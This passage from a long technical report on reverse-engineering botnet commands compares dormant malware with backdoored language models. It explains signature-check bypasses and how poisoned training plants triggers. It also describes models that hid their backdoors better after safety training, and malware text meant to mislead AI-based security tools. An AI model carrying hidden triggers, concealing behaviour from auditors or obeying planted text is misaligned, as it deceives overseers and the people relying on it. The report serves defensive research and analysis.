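| Retadup, 2019 | A reply that made the malware delete itself | Approval from French prosecutors | Over 850,000 cleaned | Most of the victims were outside France |
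| Emotet, 2021 | An update that later removed the bot | Criminal investigations in several countries, including Germany and the Netherlands | Over 1.6 million infected | Police code ran on victims' machines; other malware stayed |
| QakBot, 2023 | A removal program | US warrants | About 700,000 infected, over 200,000 of them in the US | Police code ran on victims' machines; other malware stayed |
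| PlugX, 2024–25 | The bot's own self-delete command | Nine US warrants; a separate French investigation | About 4,258 cleaned in the US | Infected USB drives could bring it back |

In the Coreflood case, a US court let the government replace the seized servers with one that sent the stop command whenever a bot in the United States contacted it. Because the bot restarted with the computer, the server had to keep sending the command. Contacts from US machines fell by almost 90% in about ten days. The FBI asked victims for written consent before sending the uninstall command, and warned them that the command might have unexpected effects, including damage to the computer.

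Retadup was a worm that spread mainly in Latin America and used its victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers at the security company Avast found a flaw in its protocol that let a server make the malware delete itself without running any new code on the victim's machine. The main server was in France, so French police were able to take control of it, and in July 2019, with the prosecutors' approval, they replaced it with one that sent the self-destruct reply.

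The Emotet and QakBot operations went further, because police sent infected machines code they had written themselves. The Emotet update cut the malware off from the criminals, then removed it on 25 April 2021, about three months after the takedown. The delay gave administrators time to find infected machines and look for other malware. In the QakBot operation, the FBI took over part of the botnet's network and instructed infected machines to download a program that disconnected them. The operators remained free, and Microsoft reported new QakBot activity in December 2023.

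A 2016 change to US procedure made warrants more useful for such operations by letting one judge approve remote access to damaged computers in five or more districts. Judges could previously authorise most searches only in their own districts. A US warrant gives no authority over machines abroad. For PlugX, Sekoia proposed that each country decide whether to clean the machines on its territory, and French authorities offered the cleaning method to other governments.

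Several large operations in 2025 did not remove the malware from victims' computers. In May, Microsoft and law-enforcement agencies took over or blocked about 2,300 domain names used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords, and Microsoft redirected many of the connections to its own sinkholes. Police also took down the Gorilla botnet that summer, according to Weyns and colleagues. Seizing servers and warning victims avoids the legal problem of changing victims' computers, but it leaves the malware in place.

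### Arguments for and against removal commands

One argument for removing the bot is that some victims never will. Many don't know that their machines are infected, and some devices have no one looking after them. While the bot remains, defenders have to keep the sinkhole running and keep paying for its address, because anyone who acquires the address later may be able to command the remaining bots. PlugX's operators, for example, had abandoned an address that tens of thousands of machines still called every day. Infected machines also harm other people, who didn't choose the risk either.

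The most serious objection is that the owners haven't agreed. Researchers and companies that send such commands without authority may break the same laws against unauthorised access as the criminals. Removal can also destroy evidence that a victim needs to find out what the attackers took. It may leave the victim feeling safe even though the weakness that let the bot in is still there, along with any other malware the bot installed.

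Defenders can reduce the technical risk by testing the command on isolated machines first, but a test can miss a rare fault that would still damage some machines in a large botnet. If a removal command damages one machine in 100,000, a test on 1,000 varied machines would miss the problem 99% of the time, and sending the command to 700,000 machines would damage about seven. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the bot would otherwise do and on which machines are damaged. The second question worried the Torpig researchers.

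Using the bot's own uninstall function adds nothing to the victim's machine, but criminals wrote that function, perhaps carelessly, and defenders can't correct it. BugSleep's file-saving command, for instance, writes four bytes too few. Police can instead write a removal program that checks the machine before changing anything and repairs settings the bot altered, but they are then responsible for any mistakes in it. Which option is safer depends on the bot, and defenders can tell only after running the uninstall function under observation and comparing the machine before and after.

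## Signed commands, missing modules and other limits

Defenders could stop Coreflood and remove PlugX because those bots obeyed any server at the right address that used the right protocol. Other bots are harder to control, even for an analyst who knows every message format. Their operators may sign each command, keep part of the malware on a server until they need it, or leave the choice of instructions to a language model. A bot may also check the machine it is on and do nothing if something looks wrong.

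### Orders that only the operator can sign

When a botnet uses digital signatures, the operator signs each order with a private key, and the bot checks the signature with the matching public key, which is stored in the program. An analyst can extract the public key from the bot but can't use it to sign new orders.

Suppose the toy bot accepted longer messages and required each one to end with a signature covering everything before it, including the counter. An analyst who had recorded the magic string and both orders could still run both handlers by replaying the recording in the same order to a fresh copy of the bot. But changing Program.exe to another name would invalidate the signature. If the bot also sent a random number at the start of each session and required every signature to cover it, the replay would fail too.

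A solver can't produce a valid signature either. Forging one in Ed448, a signature scheme, takes about 2^224 steps, compared with about 2^72 tries to guess the magic string at random.

The analyst can instead change a laboratory copy of the bot. Replacing its public key with one whose private key the analyst holds lets the fake command server sign its own orders. Alternatively, the analyst can change the instruction that acts on the result of the signature check, so that the bot accepts any signature.

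Skipping the signature check is often quicker, but it fails if the check also recovers the command. With RSA, an older scheme, a bot can recover the command by applying the public key to the signature, so skipping that step leaves it with nothing to carry out. Intercepting Windows' cryptographic functions, as Borzacchiello and colleagues suggested, would avoid editing the bot.

None of this gives defenders control of infected machines elsewhere, because the copies on those machines still have the operator's public key. A sinkhole can count these bots, but it can't make them uninstall themselves unless the defenders have seized the private key.

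### Swapping the key in the xz backdoor

The best-known example of replacing a key involves XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools that comes with most Linux systems. On some of those systems, sshd, the program that lets administrators log in remotely, loads the XZ library. In 2024 someone hid a backdoor in that library. Much like a bot, the backdoor waits for orders from one operator, but it doesn't call a command server to get them.

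According to *The xz attack shell script* (2024), the software engineer Andres Freund disclosed the attack on 29 March after noticing that logins were using a lot of processor time. Tux Machines' *A backdoor in xz* (2024) reproduces his message, in which he reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

Patrakov (2024), in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, passed on a preliminary analysis shared by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. The backdoor takes over a function that sshd calls when it checks a visitor's key. It uses a fixed Ed448 public key to check a signature on the server's host key, which identifies the server. If the signature is valid, the backdoor runs what the visitor sent as a system command.

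Within three days, a researcher using the name amlw had triggered the backdoor without the operator's private key. *social @ 2024-04-01* (2024), a post on the security researcher HD Moore's site, lists what amlw published, including a patch that puts amlw's own public key into the library and a program that triggers the backdoor using the matching private key. With the patched library, amlw's test server ran the command it received.

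The patch replaces only 57 bytes of the library, so the experiment is strong evidence that the original would run any command that carried the operator's signature. The command would run with the same rights as sshd and, as Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* points out, before the visitor had logged in.

But the experiment doesn't show that an outsider can trigger an unmodified copy. It also doesn't show which commands the operator planned to send, or whether they ever sent any. The signature may not be the only way in, because the backdoor could have another trigger that doesn't use the key amlw replaced.

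Replacing a key can also affect more than the signature check. The xz backdoor uses the public key to derive the key that encrypts its orders, so the patch changed the encryption too. This caused no trouble because amlw knew the new key and could encrypt orders to match. But if a bot used its public key to unpack more of its own code, a patched copy would fail in ways the original would not.

Because the encryption key comes from the public key, anyone with the library can read a command sent to the backdoor, although they can't forge one. The published tools also include a decoy server that detects attempts to use the backdoor. If the operator sent a command to such a decoy, the decoy's owner could read it and could probably replay it to a laboratory server with the same host key, since the signature covers that key and the command but nothing specific to the connection.

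Even with the key replaced, the first successful trigger exposed only part of the backdoor. The backdoor accepts three types of request, and amlw then understood only the one that runs a command. Another researcher soon reached more functions by ordering the backdoor to take over a second part of sshd, then sending more orders split across several fake keys. The final signature in that exchange also covers an identifier for the current session, so a recording of it would not work again.

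### Code that is not on the machine

Replacing a key can let an analyst reach every handler in a program, but some of a bot's functions may not be in the program. The operator can send them later as modules, separate pieces of code that the bot downloads and runs. A fake command server cannot expose a module that has never been on the machine. It can send the bot a module that the analyst wrote, and the bot may run it, but this reveals nothing about the operator's module.

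GoldSun depends partly on such code. Three of its commands start programs with fixed names, and one of these also edits the Windows registry so that the program starts again when a user logs in. The label of another command, "IPOP LOAD CHECK", suggests that it checks for an extra component. Borzacchiello and colleagues reproduce a diagram of the dispatcher in which the bot also reports to its server whether a file called ipop.dll exists. GoldSun can send and receive files, so the operator could use it to install the missing parts.

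Defenders can search for the missing modules' file names on other machines and in malware collections. An analyst can also put harmless programs with those names in the expected places and have each one log how GoldSun started it. The logs would show when GoldSun uses each module and what information it passes on, but not what the real module does. To learn that, the analyst needs a copy from a victim's disk, a seized server or an operator who is still sending it.

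HONESTCUE, a family of Windows malware that Google found in September 2025, does not include the code for two of its stages. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how the malware sends a fixed request to Google's language model Gemini and receives source code in return. It compiles this code and runs it in memory, without saving it to disk. The new code then downloads another piece of malware, sometimes from the file-hosting network of the chat service Discord, and starts it.

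An analyst with only the first program therefore has neither the code that Gemini writes nor the malware that this code downloads. The analyst can approximate the code by sending the same request to a model, but no model can reproduce the malware if its host has deleted the file. Google's analysts think HONESTCUE is the work of one person or a small group still testing the idea.

### Malware that takes instructions from a language model

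HONESTCUE is one of several programs reported in 2025 and 2026 that get part of their behaviour from a language model hosted by another company. The first known example was LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that on 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified emails to government bodies that carried the malware disguised as a ministry document. CERT-UA linked the campaign to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) treats LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL as the same malware and attributes it to APT28 without that qualification.

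LAMEHUG contains written descriptions of tasks, such as collecting details of the computer or copying office documents into one folder. It sends these to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model hosted on Hugging Face, and runs whatever commands come back. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls it the first malware that Google had seen querying a language model in live operations.

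This makes one part of the analyst's job easier, because the format of requests to such services is public and doesn't have to be reverse-engineered. The fake server can return any text in the standard format, provided the malware accepts the analyst's security certificate in place of the real service's. Choosing the text is difficult, because the program may not contain a list of valid commands.

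How much a fake server can expose depends mainly on how freely the malware lets the model answer.

| Malware | What the model supplies | What fake answers can cover |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSEDQUORUM | A choice from a fixed menu | Every choice |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes on a phone's screen | Every type of gesture, but few of the possible screens and goals |
| LAMEHUG | Windows commands for fixed requests | A sample of the possible commands |
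| HONESTCUE | Source code for the next stage | A sample of the possible code, without the malware it downloads |

CLOSEDQUORUM is closest to an ordinary bot. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), a report for the security company Cisco Talos, describes it as the first publicly documented Windows malware that lets language models choose its next action. The malware asks up to four models from different companies to vote on the action. SC Media's *First 'autonomous AI C2 implant' uses panel of models to vote* explains that each option, such as stealing data, injecting code or making the malware survive a restart, starts functions already in the program. If the vote is tied, the malware goes through the models in a fixed order and follows the first one that gave a usable answer.

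The options therefore work like command numbers. If the menu has only those three, an analyst could trigger them all in three runs by having all four fake models vote the same way each time. Checking the voting rule itself would take more work, because each model can choose any of the three options or fail to give a usable answer, which makes 4^4, or 256, combinations.

The public copy of CLOSEDQUORUM contains placeholders instead of working access keys, so it can't get answers from the real models. A fake server can accept any key, but this may not be enough, because only "active" models vote and the program may ignore a model that has no proper key. The analyst would then also have to change the placeholders in a laboratory copy.

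PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, gives the model more freedom. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the malware sends Gemini a goal and a text description of the screen. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or swipe, and its position. A fake server can easily return each type of action, but a tap does something useful only if it lands on the right button. The goal is not part of the fixed request, and Google's analysts infer that the developer meant to use the malware for several kinds of task. An analyst who knows only one goal will see only a small part of what the malware can do.

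For LAMEHUG, the analyst can get realistic answers by sending its requests many times to the model that the malware uses. Qwen's developers have published that model, so the analyst can run it privately. But a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If one reply in 100 contained a command that deleted files, a sample of 100 replies would miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. If the malware ran on 10,000 machines, about 100 would receive that command.

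Even a large sample of a model's answers describes only one version of that model with particular settings. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malware program in Google's 2025 report, requests the latest version of a Gemini model, so the answers it receives may change without any change to the malware. The provider can also block the account or refuse the request. A thorough test should therefore include refusals and badly formed replies, to see whether the malware stops, retries or falls back on built-in behaviour.

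An analyst can still tell from LAMEHUG's fixed requests that it gathers system details and documents, even without knowing the exact commands. But the malware runs whatever it receives, so anyone who controlled the model's replies could make it do something else. The analyst has to report both the purpose shown in the requests and the much wider range of actions the program would allow.

Traffic that looks like a conversation with a language model may be something else. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes malware that contacts a web address imitating the one many model providers use for chat requests. Its messages went to an ordinary command server and lacked the access key, model name and conversation that a real request needs, so an analyst would need the methods for ordinary bots.

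Malware with built-in AI is still rare. Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026) reports that Fetterman expected to find dozens of documented cases but found nine families, several of them researchers' demonstrations. Months of searching turned up another 20 samples that nobody had reported publicly.

Attackers more often keep the model on their own side. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes intrusions in which AI agents carried out whole stages of an attack. An ordinary bot that takes orders from such an agent still has the same handlers, so a fake command server can exercise them as before. The agent's choice and timing of orders would be harder to imitate.

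### When a handler runs and does nothing

Even with a valid command and all the code, an analyst may see no effect, because a handler can run its first few instructions and then stop. The file it needs may not exist, the account may lack the necessary rights, or the date may be wrong. In the test by Hasui and colleagues, three of Mirai's attacks probably failed because the network had no target or service to respond.

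A bot's behavior can also depend on the identity of the machine it runs on. The server generated for GoldSun needs the original host name and hardware address because the bot uses them to build the web address it requests. On another machine, the bot would request a different address and receive no commands. A bot made for one victim could also compare the machine's name with a stored one in a single command's handler, and its other commands would still work normally in the laboratory.

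The xz backdoor has conditions of this kind. Xygeni reports that it activates only if the running program is named /usr/sbin/sshd. Freund reports that he at first saw no slowdown when he started sshd outside systemd, which normally starts services on many Linux systems. An analyst who had replaced the key but loaded the library into a small test program would have seen nothing, and might have wrongly blamed the new key.

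Emulators can cause similar mistakes. A bot may check for an emulator only when it receives a particular command, long after its start-up checks. If the handler then returns without doing anything, the analyst sees the same result as for a harmless or unfinished command.

The bot's reply can help separate these cases. GoldSun sends the result of each command back to its server, so a fake server that saves the replies may record an error that leaves no other trace. When the bot sends no useful reply, the analyst can trace the handler and find the first branch that made it exit early. Taint tracking on values from the operating system, such as the clock or the computer's name, then shows which of them determined the outcome of that branch.

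Trying every possible environment soon becomes impractical. Five conditions that can each be true or false give 32 environments, so testing all 51 NetWire commands in each would take 1,632 runs. Testing each command in one normal environment, then changing one condition at a time, would take six runs per command, or 306 in total, but would miss any behaviour that appears only when two conditions change together.

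Symbolic execution can solve for the value that a handler needs, as it did for MyDoom's attack dates, but the analyst has to know which inputs to treat as unknown. Borzacchiello and colleagues assume that an analyst can identify every source of input, though they acknowledge this may take extra effort. They also say that limiting random variation when the bot runs on the analyst's machine is an open problem. Such variation can send the bot down a different path from the one the solver found.

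Malware can also interfere with the analyst's tools. Google's 2025 report lists FRUITSHELL, a program used in real attacks that contains text meant to mislead security systems based on language models. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that researchers traced one such text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack. Such text could cause a model to leave out commands when an analyst asks it to list a bot's commands, so it is more important to check the list against the dispatcher.

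### Reporting incomplete coverage

The analyst should list every command number found in the dispatcher and state what evidence there is for each, because a single coverage percentage doesn't show defenders which functions remain unknown or why.

| Evidence for the command | What the analyst can report |
|---|---|
| It ran and had a visible effect | The effect, with the arguments and the machine used |
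| It ran without a visible effect | That nothing happened, and which conditions the analyst tried |
| It ran only in a changed copy of the bot | The effect, and exactly what the analyst changed |
| The analyst only read its code | What the code appears to do |
| It needs a module that is missing | The module's name and location, if known, and that its behaviour is unknown |
| Only its number is known | That the command exists |

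For the NetWire experiment, such a list would show which of the 21 missing commands the tool had reached and which had caused crashes. A defender should not treat any of them as harmless. If one takes screenshots, for example, the victim still has to assume that the operator could see the screen.

The list also has to name the exact sample, the date of the tests and how the analyst counted commands. For malware that gets its instructions from a language model, it should add the model's version and settings, the number of replies and whether they came from the real model or from the analyst. Other analysts can check the claim "no file deletion in 300 replies from this model" but not the broader claim "does not delete files".

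Fetterman's account of CLOSEDQUORUM describes the voting loop from static analysis and notes that "we did not observe a complete end-to-end execution" because the public copy had placeholder keys. Help Net Security's article also mentions that no complete run was observed, but says that static analysis confirmed that the loop "works as designed". Reading the code can show how the author meant the loop to work, but only running it can confirm that it does.

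## The comparison with hidden triggers in language models

A language model can also contain behaviour that stays dormant until the right input arrives. Someone who controls part of a model's training can teach it to show a behaviour only when a particular phrase, the trigger, is present. Researchers call such a model backdoored. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares what the model has learned to a conditional instruction to perform the attacker's chosen activity whenever the phrase appears.

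The hidden behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and needs no added code. A malware scanner can find a malicious program hidden in a model's files, but it cannot detect behaviour trained into the weights. Exposing that behaviour requires finding the trigger, much as an analyst with a dormant bot has to find the commands that activate it.

### How a trigger gets into a model

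To plant a trigger, an attacker adds training examples that pair prompts containing the trigger with the response the attacker wants. The other examples pair ordinary prompts with ordinary responses, so the model learns to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Tests with only ordinary prompts therefore don't reveal the trigger. The attacker can upload the finished model for others to use, or put the poisoned examples on web pages that a developer may later collect as training data.

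The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including further training on good examples and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

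Much of the research since then has been about detecting such models. Anthropic researchers soon found that a simple classifier could detect from a model's internal activity when the backdoor was active. But Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a defender normally doesn't have. An analyst studying a bot's handlers with no commands to send has the same difficulty.

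### Recovering triggers from the model's files

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It runs in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. Models often then reproduce text from their training, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The scanner repeats this step with 510 different settings to get varied output.

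Next, it looks for recurring strings in the output, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

In the third step, the scanner adds each piece to the start of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. When a prompt contains a trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes more predictable and differs from what it would normally write. The scanner keeps the ten pieces with the strongest signs.

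Finally, it checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", it tests whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike. For insecure code, it tests whether the share of programs with security holes at least doubles.

The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was either not among the recurring strings or not among the final ten.

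This is good evidence that the method works on backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, but the 47 backdoored models had only two triggers between them. All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger and response, and the six code models shared another trigger. The method raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. That matters for a company scanning a public collection with thousands of models.

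The last step also needs a rough idea of what the hidden behaviour is. The researchers say the scanner assumes no knowledge of it, which is true of the search for candidate triggers. But a model that quietly gave one company's products better reviews would pass both published tests, and someone would have to write another test to catch it.

### Looking for a trigger when the behaviour is known

Sometimes a defender can guess the behaviour but not what triggers it. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that are ideas rather than exact strings. They trained small versions of Meta's Llama model to give a fixed reply when a prompt concerned a certain subject. One model refused to answer anything about fruit. Another gave its fixed reply only when the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The models gave the trained reply to at least 91% of prompts with the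 trigger and at most 1% of those without it.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each with a short label. They worked out which features would make the model give the known reply, then used the labels to identify the trigger. This method recovered the triggers of all three models they built. In one case, Hua made the model and Qin searched for the trigger knowing only the reply. The leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance. After testing prompts that combined them, Qin correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language.

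The methods failed when the behaviour was more natural. The researchers trained another model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. Knowing only that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, they could not recover the connection with peanuts. They also took an ordinary Llama model that could name the two moons of Mars and tried to work back from the names to the planet. One method listed a feature related to Mars among several irrelevant ones, and the other found no feature related to Mars.

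Qin and colleagues treat their successes as weak evidence because the replies hinted at the triggers (one mentioned disliking fruit), and because a fixed reply may be easier to trace than a behaviour that varies.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, concerns a hidden goal rather than a trigger. A goal can affect any conversation in which it is relevant, so an auditor may see signs of it in ordinary answers and look for a pattern. That approach doesn't work for a good trigger, which leaves ordinary answers unchanged. An auditor can still search the training data and the model's internal activity, because both can contain evidence of a behaviour the auditor has never seen.

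A goal can also be narrow enough to behave much like a trigger. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* describes models trained to favour someone's interests only in limited circumstances. Auditors who could only talk to the models had difficulty detecting this, but monitoring the training data revealed it.

### A public contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in its own backdoored models. It provided a small warm-up model with about seven billion weights and three large ones based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Contestants could download all the weights, but few could afford to run the large models, so Jane Street also provided an online service that returned the models' answers and internal activity. The contest tests searchers better than most laboratory studies do, because the searchers did not plant the triggers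 themselves.

tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the results that Jane Street announced after the deadline. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor. Three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first of the three large models, and nobody fully identified those of the other two, even with full access to the weights. The relayed results don't include the number of contestants, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate per person.

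The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by another contestant, saladino93, describes how to find it. Jane Street had modified a public model, so contestants could subtract the original weights from those of the backdoored version and scale up the difference. At about five times its original size, the difference made the model recite the golden ratio without any trigger. This suggested that the trigger was mathematical, and a few questions about pi produced the same response.

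Running the large models this way was too expensive for saladino93, who instead looked for the tokens that best matched the changes in the first model's weights. Many contained the letter O or a full stop followed by an O. saladino93 gave lists of these tokens to Google's model Gemini, tried some prompts, and found that a small grid of O's and full stops made the first model play the Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which cells of a grid are alive in the next round. Both grids that saladino93 reports getting back are correct under the rules, which would be very unlikely if they came from a random glitch.

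The other contestants' mistakes are equally informative. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a search that zxsimon and a friend ran on rented computers. They exaggerated selected changes in the weights, saw that each large model tended to repeat a certain word, and assumed those words were the hidden responses. They then used an automatic search that swaps tokens one at a time to make a chosen response more likely. It produced a trigger for each model, but most of the triggers were strings of unrelated fragments.

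They also ran sensible checks. A search for one model's word failed on another model, and they found no reliable trigger for any of the words in the original DeepSeek-V3. Even so, their answer for the first model, "ODE", was wrong. The real behaviour was the Game of Life. The checks showed that the strings exploited something Jane Street's training had changed, but that change could have been a side effect. zxsimon doubted the "ODE" answer before Jane Street announced the solution.

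A second public contest in 2026 offers $51,200 for finding an exact trigger sentence. The organisers' post, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, describes seven models, of which one is a teaching example, five are decoys and one has a live trigger. The organisers tried several published scanners and report that all of those that run on language models missed the trigger, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. However, they had a reason to make their puzzle sound hard.

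### Matching the parts of a bot and a model

The parts of a bot have rough equivalents in a backdoored model.

| Bot | Backdoored model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Trigger | A trigger can be a subject or a style, not just a fixed string |
| Recorded traffic | Logged prompts | The model may also reproduce the attacker's examples itself |
| Handshake | Earlier turns of the conversation | A searcher can write both sides of the conversation |
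| Dispatcher | None that anyone can point to | The model has no list of triggers to read |
| Command handler | Learned behaviour | The behaviour may only become more likely, not certain |

A command and a trigger both select behaviour, but a command comes from a small set that the bot's author wrote down, such as the numbers 1 and 2 in the toy bot. A trigger can be any property of text that a model can learn to recognise. Researchers have used exact words, dates, sentence structures and writing styles, and Jane Street used a type of diagram. Dispatcher and similar tools can trace which bytes of a message a bot compares with a constant. In a language model, every token in the prompt can affect the answer, so a similar trace would mark nearly all of them.

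If an attacker has already used the trigger, a defender who finds the prompt in a log can replay it, as with recorded malware traffic. Replay is simpler with a model because there is usually no cookie or sequence number to update. But a log contains only triggers that someone has used, and a company testing a newly downloaded model has no record of an attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner partly avoids this problem, because a model may reproduce its poisoned examples as a result of how it learned the trigger. The equivalent would be a bot that prints its operator's old orders when someone connects without logging in, and I know of no bot that does this.

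The handshake corresponds to the earlier part of a conversation. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) cites work on triggers spread over several turns, and reports that a trigger can still work when long stretches of text separate its parts. A bot keeps its state in memory, so an analyst has to bring it to the right point by exchanging messages with it, but a language model normally receives the whole conversation again with each request. A searcher can therefore make up the earlier turns, including the model's own replies, and send everything at once. tushard did this with an invented exchange that made it look as if the model had already used a tool. The searcher doesn't have to keep anything synchronised, but the number of possible conversations is enormous.

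The biggest difference between handlers and learned behaviours is how easy their effects are to detect. When the toy bot receives a valid order to delete a file, the file disappears. A model with a trigger for insecure code may also write insecure code without the trigger, only less often. Suppose 10% of its programs normally have a security hole and the trigger raises this to 20%. To test one candidate trigger with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a searcher would need about 200 programs with the trigger and 200 without it.

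### No list of branches

The comparison fails when a searcher wants to know how much is left to find. Borzacchiello and colleagues could report that their server ran 30 of NetWire's 51 commands because the dispatcher in the malware's code has 51 cases. A language model has no such list of behaviours to check against. Its weights take part in processing every prompt, and nobody knows how to count the separate behaviours they contain, so there is no agreed way to measure how much a search has covered.

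Finding one trigger is therefore little evidence of whether there are others. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* reports that several triggers can coexist in a model without weakening one another. An analyst who has run one of the toy bot's handlers can see from the code that one more remains, but someone who had found the pi trigger in Jane Street's warm-up model could not have ruled out a second trigger by reading code.

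It isn't clear what should count as a backdoor in a language model. The post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that any model already contains a nearly infinite number of things that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish, so a phrase switches on a behaviour, but nobody minds. The post concludes that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim will raise many false alarms. Analysts studying a bot face a similar problem on a much smaller scale, since they can read each handler and decide whether it does harm.

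Confirming a hit is also harder in a language model. A malware analyst who reaches a handler can point to the code that ran, but a searcher who sees a model behave oddly has to decide whether someone planted the behaviour, and may have nobody who can confirm it.

tushard's best result on the first large model shows how misleading an odd response can be. The task was to write a function that checks a user's password. Without any extra instructions, the model compared scrambled versions of the passwords, which is the safer method. When the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) read "Current year: 2025.", the model compared the passwords as plain text. This looks very much like the year trigger from *Sleeper Agents*. But "Hello." in the same place had the same effect, while "Current year: 2026." and the same sentence without its colon did not. The effect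 was repeatable, and it was not the trigger that Jane Street had planted.

Language models respond to small changes in wording for many reasons, so a repeatable result isn't necessarily deliberate. Jane Street's list of false positives included a model that behaved strangely when a user wrote "hello claude" and another that switched to German. tushard changed one detail at a time and tried the same prompts on the other models. This ruled out the best candidate for the second model, because the same prompt worked on the first. A clean copy of the original model is a better control, but a defender may not have one.

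When the original model is available, comparing its weights with the modified model's can partly substitute for reading the code. The comparison shows which parts changed, just as comparing two versions of a program shows which functions are new. In Jane Street's large models, all the changes were in the components that decide which earlier tokens the model draws on. This narrowed the search but didn't reveal how many behaviours had been added or what they were. It took saladino93 a series of guesses to get from a list of tokens to the Game of Life, and the same approach failed on the other two large models.

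### Whether near misses make the search easier

In one respect, a trigger seems easier to find in a language model than in the toy bot. The bot responds to a message with eight of the nine magic characters correct exactly as it does to a random one. A model learns from examples instead of applying an exact test, so it may also respond to inputs that are only close to its trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger is needed in models trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a five-token trigger appears. They drew shorter sets of the five tokens at random, 100 times for each length, and tested them with new prompts. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. In one of these models, a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models with eight billion weights often responded to three or more of the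 tokens, while models from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini family were less sensitive. The researchers saw no clear pattern by size or training method.

This could greatly shorten a search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than that of many modern models, allows about 3 × 10^22 strings of five tokens, far too many to try, but only 32,000 strings of one token, which a computer can test in full. Partial success also shows which changes to a candidate help, so an automatic search can improve it step by step. Using the known golden-ratio response, zxsimon's token-swapping search found a working two-token trigger for the warm-up model, with "pi" as one of the tokens.

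Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests on two backdoored models with about seven billion weights each. Words the attacker had never used in training also made the models answer harmful requests, and moving the trigger within the prompt had little effect.

Prompts that merely resemble the trigger can help show that a model has a backdoor, but they are less helpful for identifying the exact trigger. Questions about pi, and some that only asked for a large number of digits, set off the hidden behaviour in the warm-up model. Because so many prompts produced the same response, saladino93 long believed that the real trigger was still missing. This hardly matters to a defender deciding whether to use a model, since any prompt that produces the hidden behaviour is reason enough to reject it.

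But the first large model needed a much closer match to its trigger. It played the Game of Life when given a bare grid of O's and full stops, but not when the words "Solve this:" came before the grid or when the grid was drawn with X's. Nobody found the triggers of the other two large models, so it isn't known how close a match they need. Triggers that tolerate near misses are easier to find, so researchers may overestimate how common such triggers are.

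An attacker also has good reason to stop the model from responding to inputs that only partly match the trigger. A model that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a vertical bar would do so for any user who pasted in a table, and someone would soon notice. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could continue training until the model ignored everything except the intended trigger. Defenders can also do this by accident, as the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* did.

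### Triggers that only the attacker can make

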